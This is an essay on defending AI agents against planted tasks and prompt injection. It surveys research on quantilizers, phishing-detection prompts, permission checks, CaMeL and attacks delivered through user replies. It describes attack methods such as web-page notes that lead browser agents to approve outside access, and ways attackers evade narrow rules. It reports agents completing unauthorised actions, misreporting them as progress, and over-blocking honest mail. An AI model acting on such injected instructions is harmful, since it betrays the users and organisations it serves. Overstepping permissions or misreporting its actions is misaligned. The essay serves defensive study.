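In the example with three outputs, a moderate preference for high scores does better than either extreme. Always taking the highest score gives a quality of 0.4, while the model's ordinary mix averages 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the flawed output a fifth of the time and the best one otherwise, for an average of 0.80. With q = 0.5, the average rises to 0.88.

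*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee that a quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If an agent chooses at random from the ten most appealing of its 100 tasks, q is 0.1, so a planted task that makes up 1% of the pool has at most a 10% chance of being chosen, compared with 37% or 91% for an agent that takes its favourite. The same reasoning limits the expected harm to ten times that of following the base distribution.

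A tenfold increase in the chance of picking the planted task may still be far too much. With the earlier benefit of 1 and harm of 50, an agent that takes the highest-scoring task loses about 18 units per choice on average when the planted task scores 0.99. Choosing at random from the top ten cuts the loss to about 4, while choosing at random from all 100 gives a small gain. An agent that makes 20 separate choices from the top ten, with a new planted task each time, has an 88% chance of picking at least one planted task. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave badly in repeated games.

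The guarantee also depends on who controls the base distribution. If it consists of whatever tasks are on offer, an attacker who can post ten planted tasks instead of one can fill the whole top ten. A base distribution that reflects what a careful employee would do is harder to flood, because posting more tasks doesn't change how that employee behaves. But it would be hardest to build for unfamiliar work, where a good shortcut and a trap might look equally unusual.

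Carey adds that the guarantee holds when there is a limit to how far the score can understate an option's true value. This condition suits planted tasks, which are dangerous because their appeal overstates their value. In experiments with three simulated games, systems trained to maximise a flawed score got high scores but did badly at what the designer wanted. Quantilizers did better than these systems in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the one game where the theory offered a guarantee.

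An agent can pick at random from plausible actions only when it has discretion over which one to take. A user who asks an agent to pay invoice 204 does not want it to pick at random from ten plausible payments.

### When everything checks out

A perfectly appealing task might arouse suspicion, and so might perfect agreement among pieces of evidence. The reasoning about agreement is better developed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion if the unanimity makes a hidden fault in the process more likely.

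Their main example is a police line-up. From earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and that witnesses then choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Before the line-up, the chance of guilt is 50%. Their model gives these results when every witness picks the suspect:

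| Witnesses, all in agreement | Chance that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

The first few witnesses who identify the suspect make guilt more likely. But in a fair line-up, each witness has only about an even chance of picking a guilty suspect, so ten in a row would rarely do so, while a biased line-up produces that result quite easily. By the thirteenth unanimous witness, the line-up was almost certainly biased, and the identifications are almost no evidence of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the chance of guilt to 95%.

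Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict. They conclude that decision-makers who act once the evidence reaches a certain level may also need an upper limit, beyond which they assume something has gone wrong.

The same reasoning can apply to an agent that counts signs of legitimacy, since a message missing one sign can be more trustworthy than a message with all of them. Suppose the agent looks for five signs, such as a project name, a reference number and a mention of an earlier meeting. Each sign appears independently in 60% of honest messages. Attackers write the whole message themselves, so each sign appears in 95% of planted ones. If 1% of messages are planted, a message with all five signs has a 9.1% chance of being a trap, while one with exactly four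 has a 0.8% chance.

The result depends on three conditions, all of which those figures meet. First, the attacker must produce the signs more consistently than honest senders do. If honest senders included each sign 98% of the time, as a supplier's billing software might, a message with all five would be slightly less likely than average to be a trap. Second, the attacker must control the signs. A matching order in the principal's own records, which an outsider can't edit, is reassuring however neatly it fits. Third, planted messages must be common enough to matter, because a ratio of about 10 raises a base rate of one in a million to only about one in 100,000.

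An attack also differs from the line-up in that a planted message is malicious by definition, whereas a biased line-up is equally likely for guilty and innocent suspects. In the line-up, the chance of guilt therefore falls back towards the 50% it started from and no lower. With a possible attack, perfect agreement can leave the agent with more reason for suspicion than it had before it read anything. Gunn and colleagues' model allows for such a link between the fault and the answer. They note that if 80% of the faulty cases pointed one way, the probability would settle at 80%.

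Additional weak evidence can also make a claim less probable. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes cases where this happens because the new evidence suggests that people have taken an interest in the question and still have no strong evidence. An email that gives six reasons to believe a payment is approved, but doesn't cite the approval record when doing so would be easy, might deserve less trust than one that gives only two reasons.

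An upper limit has a drawback, which Gunn and colleagues illustrate with a casino that throws out anyone on a winning streak. The casino would catch some cheats but soon have no customers. An agent that turned away the most complete and best-documented requests would likewise drive away the people who prepare their requests most carefully. Attackers who knew about the rule could also get around it easily by leaving something out.

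### Anthropic's rule about persuasive arguments

Anthropic has adopted a rule of this general form for a small set of extreme cases. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to think and behave, includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to someone trying to build a weapon capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to stay firm when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of these limits, including an argument of its own, though it can still find the argument interesting and plausible. In an earlier draft, which became public in late 2025, Anthropic added that a persuasive case for crossing such a line should make Claude more suspicious that something is wrong. Anthropic expects to keep revising the document.

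Staying firm against a persuasive argument and becoming more suspicious because of it are separate rules, and only the second treats persuasiveness as evidence. Staying firm would make sense even if good arguments were a sign of honesty. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 requests to cross a hard limit are illegitimate, and that a persuasive argument is ten times as common in the legitimate ones. After a persuasive argument, Claude should still put the odds at about 100 to 1 that the request is illegitimate. Since the possible harm is enormous, it should refuse, and it can do so without deciding whether the quality of the argument makes the request more or less suspicious.

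Most ordinary tasks are honest, the harm they could do is usually limited, and the agent exists to do them. A persuasive explanation of why an invoice is due today is normally honest too. Applying the constitution's rule here would make the agent suspicious without the high rate of deception and the high stakes that justify the rule.

Some agents already struggle with honest requests, such as GPT-5.4 in *SEA* and the agents that set aside most honest emails in Tan and colleagues' tests. Making these agents warier of well-made requests would probably prevent few attacks and lose a good deal of useful work.

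A broad rule against trusting persuasive arguments could also make an agent ignore good reasons to stop, such as a colleague's clear and convincing warning that a supplier's bank details are fake. Limiting the rule to arguments for acting would avoid that, but some harmful actions are presented as precautions, like the removal of a working security certificate in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

The case for extending the rule to arguments about the agent's own limits, like the one in the restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT, is stronger. Honest colleagues seldom explain to an AI agent why it is allowed to do something, because the permission normally comes from the principal or is already in the system. An attacker often has to supply it. To use invented figures again, if such statements appeared in 20% of planted messages and 0.2% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio would be 100,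 and with a base rate of 1% about half of the messages containing them would be planted. It is plausible that these statements are more common in planted messages, and the agent would hold up only 0.2% of honest messages instead of the 30% it turned away for being clear. The same reasoning applies to a message that explains why the agent need not check with anyone, or why a restriction doesn't apply this time.

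## What happens when attackers learn which cues an agent trusts or distrusts?

If agents began to distrust clear tasks, attackers could easily write less clearly. The cue is useful only while planted and honest tasks differ in clarity. Once attackers have adapted, an agent that still refuses clear tasks turns away honest people and stops few attacks. Cues that are hard to fake stay useful longer, but being slightly more suspicious of clear tasks may still help while attackers are slow to adapt.

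### How clarity stops being a clue

In the earlier invented example, 100 of 10,000 tasks were planted. Of the planted tasks, 90% were clear, compared with 30% of the honest ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Attackers can lower that ratio by making their tasks rougher, for example with typos or a rambling opening. The table shows the effect if honest senders don't change how they write. The last column gives the net gain from refusing every clear task, if an honest task brings a benefit of 1 and a planted one does harm of 50.

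| Planted tasks that are clear | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a clear task is planted | Chance that an unclear task is planted | Net gain from refusing clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2.9% | 0.14% | +1,530 |
| 60% | 2 | 2.0% | 0.57% | +30 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | −1,470 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.34% | 1.3% | −2,470 |

At a ratio of 1, the agent learns nothing from the wording. Refusing clear tasks stops being worthwhile well before the ratio falls that far, when about 59% of planted tasks are still clear. If attackers go further and make clear wording rarer in planted tasks than in honest ones, an agent that refuses clear tasks is refusing the safer ones.

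An attacker can roughen a message with typos without changing the requested action, but making the action itself vague can ruin the attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, explicit requests to save false information worked far more often than indirect ones. A sensible attacker would therefore keep the instruction precise and roughen the text around it. An agent could respond by distrusting any message that names a definite action, but it would then distrust most useful requests too.

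### Why some cues are harder to fake

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and can change his features before Jury applies it, but he does so only if the change costs less than he gains by being accepted. In the paper's example of school admissions, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who learn that a school counts books can buy books that nobody reads.

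An attacker faces the same choice about a plausibility cue. Let c be the cost of faking it, g the gain if the agent acts, and p₀ and p₁ the chances that the agent acts without the cue and with it. Faking the cue is worthwhile if

c < g × (p₁ − p₀).

If a false invoice is worth $5,000 and a cue raises the chance of payment from 10% to 30%, the attacker should be willing to spend up to $1,000 on that cue. Wording costs almost nothing, and a web domain costs about $10 a year, or a tenth of a cent per agent if the attacker uses it against 10,000 agents.

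A cue can be reliable even if it costs honest senders nothing. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal such as a qualification can be informative if able workers find it cheaper to get than less able ones do. The handicap principle, a related idea in biology, holds that signals must be costly to be honest, but *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a broad class of mathematical models, honest signals can cost nothing or even benefit the sender. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. An agent therefore doesn't need to make honest suppliers prove themselves at great expense. An invoice that matches an order in the principal's own records costs a real supplier nothing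 extra, while an outsider might have to break into the records to fake the match.

Attackers can't change some features without giving up the attack. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what spammers would lose by changing each feature. The method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming, although the researchers simulated the spammers' responses. A spammer who wants people to open a malicious link can reword the message but can't remove the link. Similarly, an attacker can rewrite everything in a false invoice except the part that sends them the money. The action a message requests is therefore a more reliable cue than its style.

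### When a costly signal becomes cheap

A cue can also lose its value because technology makes it easier to produce. Before language models, tailoring a job application took time, so employers could treat it as a sign of a serious candidate. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short projects. Before language models were widely used, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, with bids ranging from $30 to $250. Tailored applications reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once language models were widely used, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

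*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same site around April 2023, when the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake but may favour established workers over newcomers.

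Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carried no information, and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hires, completed jobs or wages, though they call this result preliminary. Both could be right, since the totals can stay the same while employers hire different people.

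Premise alignment may be losing value as a cue for the same reason. A phisher once had to research a target's job to write a convincing message about it. Language models can now do much of that work, and Tan and colleagues automated the tailoring of emails to particular agents. An agent that trusts a message because it fits the task is relying on a cue that has become much easier to fake.

### A phishing rule that attackers could satisfy

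The closest experiment on agents is *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, by the independent researcher Ron Litvak. Litvak had 11 models judge 2,000 emails under each of ten system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for a total of 220,000 decisions. Half of the emails were phishing, with real malicious links and text that a language model had written. For each email, the model either went ahead with the link or blocked it.

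The prompt could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another, which told it that it was the assistant to a busy executive who valued efficiency. But warier prompts mostly stopped phishing by making the models more suspicious of all email. When told to put security first, the models let through an average of 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones.

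Litvak then looked for a more specific rule. Phishers often send an email from one domain, such as a free mail service, and link to another. When a prompt told the models to check whether the two domains matched, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails with a false positive rate of 3.8%.

An attacker can satisfy this rule by registering one domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The two domains matched in 73 of the phishing emails. The table compares the share of these 73 emails that the models caught with the share they caught of the other phishing emails, averaged over all 11 models.

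| Instruction to the model | Other phishing caught | Phishing with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Check the domains and distrust the email's content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Minimal instruction | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |

The domain rule lost about half its effectiveness, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the emails with matching domains. With a minimal instruction, the models caught more of these emails than of the rest, so they weren't simply harder to recognise.

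The models had applied the rule correctly, but the attacker controlled whether the domains matched. Litvak analysed 281 of the longer answers in which a model let one of these emails through. The reasoning followed the rule in 98% of them, and about two-thirds explicitly cited the matching domains. In roughly a tenth, the model noticed something odd, such as a strange path in the link, and dismissed it because the domains matched. Although their instructions were to decide "primarily" on the domains, the models treated a match as the only test.

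Narrow rules also lowered detection in models that already caught most phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught an average of 94.6% under six general prompts but 75.4% under the domain rule. GPT-5.2 lost about ten percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about seven. But Haiku had caught so much phishing under the general prompts largely by blocking almost everything, including 81.2% of honest mail. With the best of Litvak's narrow rules, it caught 90.9% of phishing and blocked only 7.1% of honest mail, so it told the two apart much better.

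That improvement may not carry over to a real inbox. In 98.4% of the honest emails, the sender's domain matched the link's, but colleagues routinely send links to other sites, such as Google Docs or Zoom. When Litvak tested 100 honest emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. If 30% of an office's honest mail contained such links, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate would rise from 3.8% to about 24%.

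With only 73 matched-domain emails, each model's result is uncertain by 10 to 12 points either way. This is enough to show a large average drop, but not to rank models with similar scores. The emails were also in the set from the start, so no attacker wrote them in response to the rule. The experiment therefore shows how badly the rule fails once attackers adapt, but not how soon they would adapt.

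Litvak tried to repair the rule by allowing models to block anything suspicious even when the domains matched. Ten of the 11 models then caught more of the matched-domain emails, but the share of legitimate mail they blocked varied widely. GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% and blocked 67.6%. Litvak also reran ten emails that had got past the repaired rule on three models, and most got through again. Because Litvak picked emails that had already succeeded, the rerun doesn't measure how often the repaired rule would fail. Attackers choose their own domain names, and the models' answers show that they judged unfamiliar domains partly by whether the names sounded established, which helps explain the failures.

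### What honest people lose

Even when penalising clarity works against attackers, it makes an agent refuse some tasks from honest people who write well. AI writing detectors have a similar problem, since they also judge text partly by its style. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a language model to polish 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the abstracts' age. After the researchers put the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%, so people who didn't hide their use of AI would have been more likely to be flagged than people who did.

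The parallel is imperfect because the model did more than correct grammar, so some universities might object to the polishing itself. But an agent that distrusted clear requests would create the same imbalance, because an attacker, unlike an honest supplier, has a reason to disguise a message.

A rule about style can also affect some kinds of honest work more than others. One of Karr and colleagues' detectors flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts in their original form, though some of the authors may have used AI. It is also hard to predict how a detector will respond to good writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional human editing. After editing, the share flagged as AI-written fell by 10.7 percentage points with one detector and rose by 5.8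 points with another.

A stricter rule may protect the organisation that uses it while burdening everyone it judges. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in its model, any gain an institution makes by guarding against gaming increases the burden on individuals. It also shows that the burden can be heaviest for disadvantaged groups. If a rule penalised clarity, those groups might include people who use templates or writing software because they find English difficult.

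Clear instructions also prevent mistakes, because they leave an agent less to guess. A single loose word can cause a mistake, as "primarily" did in Litvak's prompt, though a person would probably have understood that it left room for other evidence. If principals wrote vaguely to avoid refusals, they would also make their agents easier to attack.

Some evidence suggests that people would learn to write worse. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, reports that some of the strongest student writers tone down their style to avoid being flagged. Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* describes students sharing AI prompts that add deliberate grammatical mistakes. These are anecdotes, but in an experiment reported in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers warned that software would scan their work for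 AI did not measurably change how they wrote. Their submissions averaged 0.953 on a scale where 1 means an exact copy of a chatbot's message, compared with 0.978 for unwarned writers. People may adapt only when they expect a real penalty, and a supplier whose invoices keep being refused would have good reason to adapt.

### When a small penalty may still pay

Some attackers will adapt slowly or not at all. In the example with 10,000 tasks, refusing clear tasks is worthwhile until about half of the attackers have made theirs as rough as honest ones. It can remain worthwhile even after every attacker has switched to unclear tasks, as long as those work less than about a third as often as clear ones. The results in *Hidden in Memory* suggest that vague requests might be that much less effective, but clear requests with a few typos probably wouldn't be.

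A smaller penalty also gives attackers less reason to adapt. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should put on something people can manipulate. In their model, what the decision-maker observes is

x = η + m × β × γ,

where η is the person's true value, γ is their skill at gaming, m is how easy the measure is to manipulate, and β is the weight the decision-maker gives it. A larger weight leads to more gaming.

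The paper's example compares three weights. A weight of 1 would be right if nobody gamed the measure. Once people do, the decision-maker can keep re-estimating the weight until it agrees with the data, at 0.7. But a weight of about 0.6 is better still, because people then game the measure less, which makes it more informative. The table gives the average squared error in a simple case that fits those weights, with η and γ independent, each with variance 1, and m² = 0.87.

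| Weight on the measure | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Ignoring the measure is the worst choice here, and trusting it fully is almost as bad. The decision-maker also has to keep the weight at 0.6, even though the data would justify about 0.75. A developer could face the same temptation to increase the weight. When attackers stop adding roughness to their tasks, clarity again looks like a good sign of an attack, but penalizing it more heavily would lead them to adapt once more.

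This supports giving clarity less weight than current attacks would justify, though not necessarily ignoring it. How much less depends on m, and the best weight approaches zero as manipulation becomes very easy. Attackers can easily add typos, so the right penalty on polished writing is probably tiny. The model covers only accuracy, and the harm a penalty does to honest people is a reason to make it even smaller.

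Developers could measure how easy each cue is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, did this in Kenya with an app that recorded how people used their phones. They offered randomly chosen rewards for particular behaviour, such as sending more texts, and measured how much people changed what they did. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. They then built rules that allowed for this manipulation, and paid people if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Revealing how the rules worked reduced accuracy by 17% for standard rules and 6% for the adjusted ones. Participants could earn at most about 1,000 shillings in some of these tests, so an attacker after a company's bank account would presumably try much harder.

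Keeping the penalty secret might delay attackers. Hardt and colleagues warn that details of a rule can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise assumes that people will keep trying to manipulate a rule they cannot see. Attackers who can test drafts privately would not need to know the rule.

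Litvak still recommends narrow rules for organisations that mainly face ordinary phishing, which makes up most real attacks. This is reasonable if the organisation's honest mail rarely links to other domains. But attackers with the most to gain have the most reason to pay for a domain or rewrite a message, so cues that are easy to evade are likely to fail first for the agents that can do the most damage.

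## What should an agent check before acting on an attractive task?

Before acting on an attractive task, an agent should check who originated the action, whether its own task requires it, and whether its principal has permitted it. An attacker can easily change how a request looks, but usually can't change what the principal asked for or allowed. These checks are most reliable when software outside the model enforces them, because a model may break a rule it has been given. When a task looks easy, the agent can then run these checks, and should seldom refuse for that reason alone.

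### Source, necessity and authorisation

Xu and colleagues designed such a check against their own attack, in which a website gives correct help before asking for something harmful. It applies to operations on an organisation's list of sensitive ones. An action a goes ahead only if

Source(a) × Necessity(a) × Authorisation(a) = 1,

where each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The source check passes if the action comes from the user or a system rule, or if the user has explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation. The necessity check passes if no safe path would reach the user's goal without the action. For the authorisation check, the agent looks up the originator and the type of operation in a permission table and treats anything unlisted as denied. When a check fails, the agent takes a safe path if there is one and otherwise reports that it is stuck.

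In the earlier case, a "mandatory" notice on an outside marketplace got an agent to load a package of rules. The source check fails because neither the user nor a system rule called for the package. The necessity check fails because the agent's existing connection had already delivered all the data. The authorisation check fails because the permission table doesn't let an outside marketplace load rules or restart jobs. An agent that ran these checks would keep the existing connection and finish the task. Checking only whether the package was genuine would not have helped, because the package matched the marketplace's description.

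The table compares this check with four other defences. Xu and colleagues wrote all five as instructions in the agent's prompt.

| Defence | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Give web content low priority | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Match identifiers against a registry | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
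| Label data by trustworthiness (after CaMeL) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Separate instructions from facts (after StruQ) | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Source, necessity and authorisation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

Stopping every attack while completing every task is impressive, but the test favoured the defence because the researchers did not adapt their attack to it. When Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter for injected text, it stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the attacks they had revised to get past it. An attacker who knew about the three checks could try to pass off a request as a system rule, or persuade the agent that the safe path was no longer available.

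The agent also received a complete permission table in advance, which few organisations could supply. In all 56 workplaces, the agent could finish its task without the harmful action. A blanket ban on those actions would have scored just as well, so the test doesn't show whether the check allows a sensitive action when a task requires it.

The comparison with other defences is also weak, because the researchers tested only prompts that imitated CaMeL and StruQ. The original versions rely on software or special training.

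### Approvals that the task never called for

A check that exists only in the prompt works only if the model applies it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) compared this kind of instruction with a check that the receiving service runs.

In the main scenario, a user asks a browser agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presents an access review as holding up the work. The agent follows a link to the review, where an outside application requests access to the user's account, and clicks "Approve access". It then reports the approval as progress. In a second scenario, the user asks for any pending setup work, and the agent registers an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

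Hossen ran these attacks 73 times on agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and the agents completed the unauthorised action every time. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, they never attempted it. The 100% success rate applies only to these direct, visible notes. On another version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs, and in none when the note was less direct and in small print.

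Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and that it should not trust text on web pages. The model still approved access in seven of ten attacks. With the same instruction, it approved access in one in ten attacks on pages whose labels and addresses made each party's role obvious. A defence can therefore look strong only because the test pages make the attack easy to recognise.

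The service's check worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the task authorised, such as which application could access which account. It then compared each request with the list. The agents still tried to take the attacker's action in all 70 attack runs with this check, often more than once, and the service rejected every attempt. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

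Those 70 rejections were almost guaranteed, because the list was empty for every attack task. A better test of the check was a task that named the right application but a different account from the one on the page. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight runs and did not try to approve the account.

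The main difficulty is producing the list. Hossen's software could extract it from only two fixed forms of request. A real service would also need to detect that an agent was acting and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. A vague request, such as one for "any pending setup tasks", names no address, so the service would reject even a legitimate address until the user restated the request.

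Blocking the agent does not always end the attack. In 49 of the 53 blocked attempts to approve access, the agent's final answer advised users to approve the access themselves, which would complete the attack. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, without relying on the agent's summary.

### Checking what leaves the system

Some defences work without a list of everything the user has authorised. One is source-sink analysis, an established software security method that OpenAI uses. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the attack that worked on ChatGPT, the source was the restructuring email and the sink was the ability to send an employee's details to an outside address.

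Even opening a link can leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends the full web address to the site, which commonly records it, so an attacker can steal data by getting an agent to open an address that contains it. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, is designed to detect when a link would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way.

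This check is based on where the information is going, so it doesn't depend on recognising a persuasive email. But it also interrupts people during legitimate work. In an example from an OpenAI help page, a link to a car search also reveals that the user lives in London. ChatGPT decides when to ask the user partly from OpenAI's scans of websites, and it asks about every link to a site that has opted out of those scans.

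Safe Url also has gaps. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's review, suggests that small amounts of data could still leak and that some OpenAI developers might not apply the safeguard to every product. Safe Url only addresses information leaving the system, so it would not stop an agent from deleting files or paying a false invoice. OpenAI's broader advice, which covers such cases, is that developers should ask what controls they would place on a human employee in the same position.

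### Making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a stricter design that prevents outside text from adding steps to an agent's plan. It uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The second model reads emails, web pages and other outside material, but can't call any tools.

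Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, passes them to the second model for a summary, and emails the result. If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to delete a folder, the agent can't follow it because the program has no step that deletes a folder.

The attacker could still corrupt the summary, so CaMeL also tracks data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries a label recording its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against its policies and allows or denies the call. A policy might stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

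*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. Across five models, CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. It also lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used no data policies, so these results reflect only the effect of CaMeL's fixed plans. The attacks were also fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

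Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. Sometimes a result shows that the work needs another step, and a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its program already allows for it. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", where nobody can plan the work before reading the list.

A fixed plan also doesn't ensure that the values in it are right. If the user asks for a refund, the plan will include a refund, and a false amount in a customer's message could end up in it. Preventing this requires a policy on the amount or on where it may come from.

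Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL against attacks that adapted to each defence. Of the ten defences they compared, it gave the best overall protection but caused the largest loss of completed work on four of the five models. Two less restrictive designs, Progent and ROPE, reduced completed work by at most seven points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. Progent limits which tools an agent can use for a given request. ROPE, which some of the same researchers designed, accepts a sensitive detail only if it traces back to the user. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters and prompts.

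CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three agents, each protected by CaMeL, summarise information about job applicants and send it to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the contents as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

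The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. After that, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded, but the completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. An agent should therefore trace an action to its original source, even when the immediate request comes from a trusted colleague or another agent.

### When asking the user brings in the attacker

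An agent that can't tell what its principal wants can ask, but the reply may contain an attack. Sehwag and colleagues found with *ASPI* that attacks in these replies often work better than attacks in ordinary tool results. The table gives each model's results for attacks in tool results, where the request was complete, and for attacks in replies, where the request was missing one detail.

| Model | Attack in a tool result | Attack in the reply | Change on the same scenarios, in points |
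|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | +22.9 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | +31.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | +33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | +25.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | +46.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | +18.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | +10.2 |

The percentages for tool results cover all 728 scenarios, but those for replies cover only the scenarios in which the model asked a question (54% to 81% of them, depending on the model). The last column compares the two on the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that didn't become more vulnerable.

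However, its resistance depended on how the reply arrived. In the table, the reply came through a tool for asking the user. When the same kind of attack came as an ordinary user message after the question, Claude Opus 4.7 carried it out 58.3% of the time, and the other models 47.8% to 90.6% of the time. Some of this obedience is reasonable because agents are supposed to follow their users, but it is a mistake to treat everything that arrives through the user's channel as the user's own wish.

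Sehwag and colleagues describe several ways an attacker's text can enter that channel. The user might copy the answer from a document the attacker has altered. The agent might ask its question in a shared workplace chat where other people can reply, or the reply might pass through software that adds outside material.

Two simple defences helped only partly. A filter for suspicious text reduced attack success on Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%. The needed answer and the malicious instruction often came in the same message, so neither defence could simply discard the message. Agents often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so Siegel (2026), in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, warns that a finished task can hide a successful attack. Siegel recommends treating replies from any channel as potentially untrusted.

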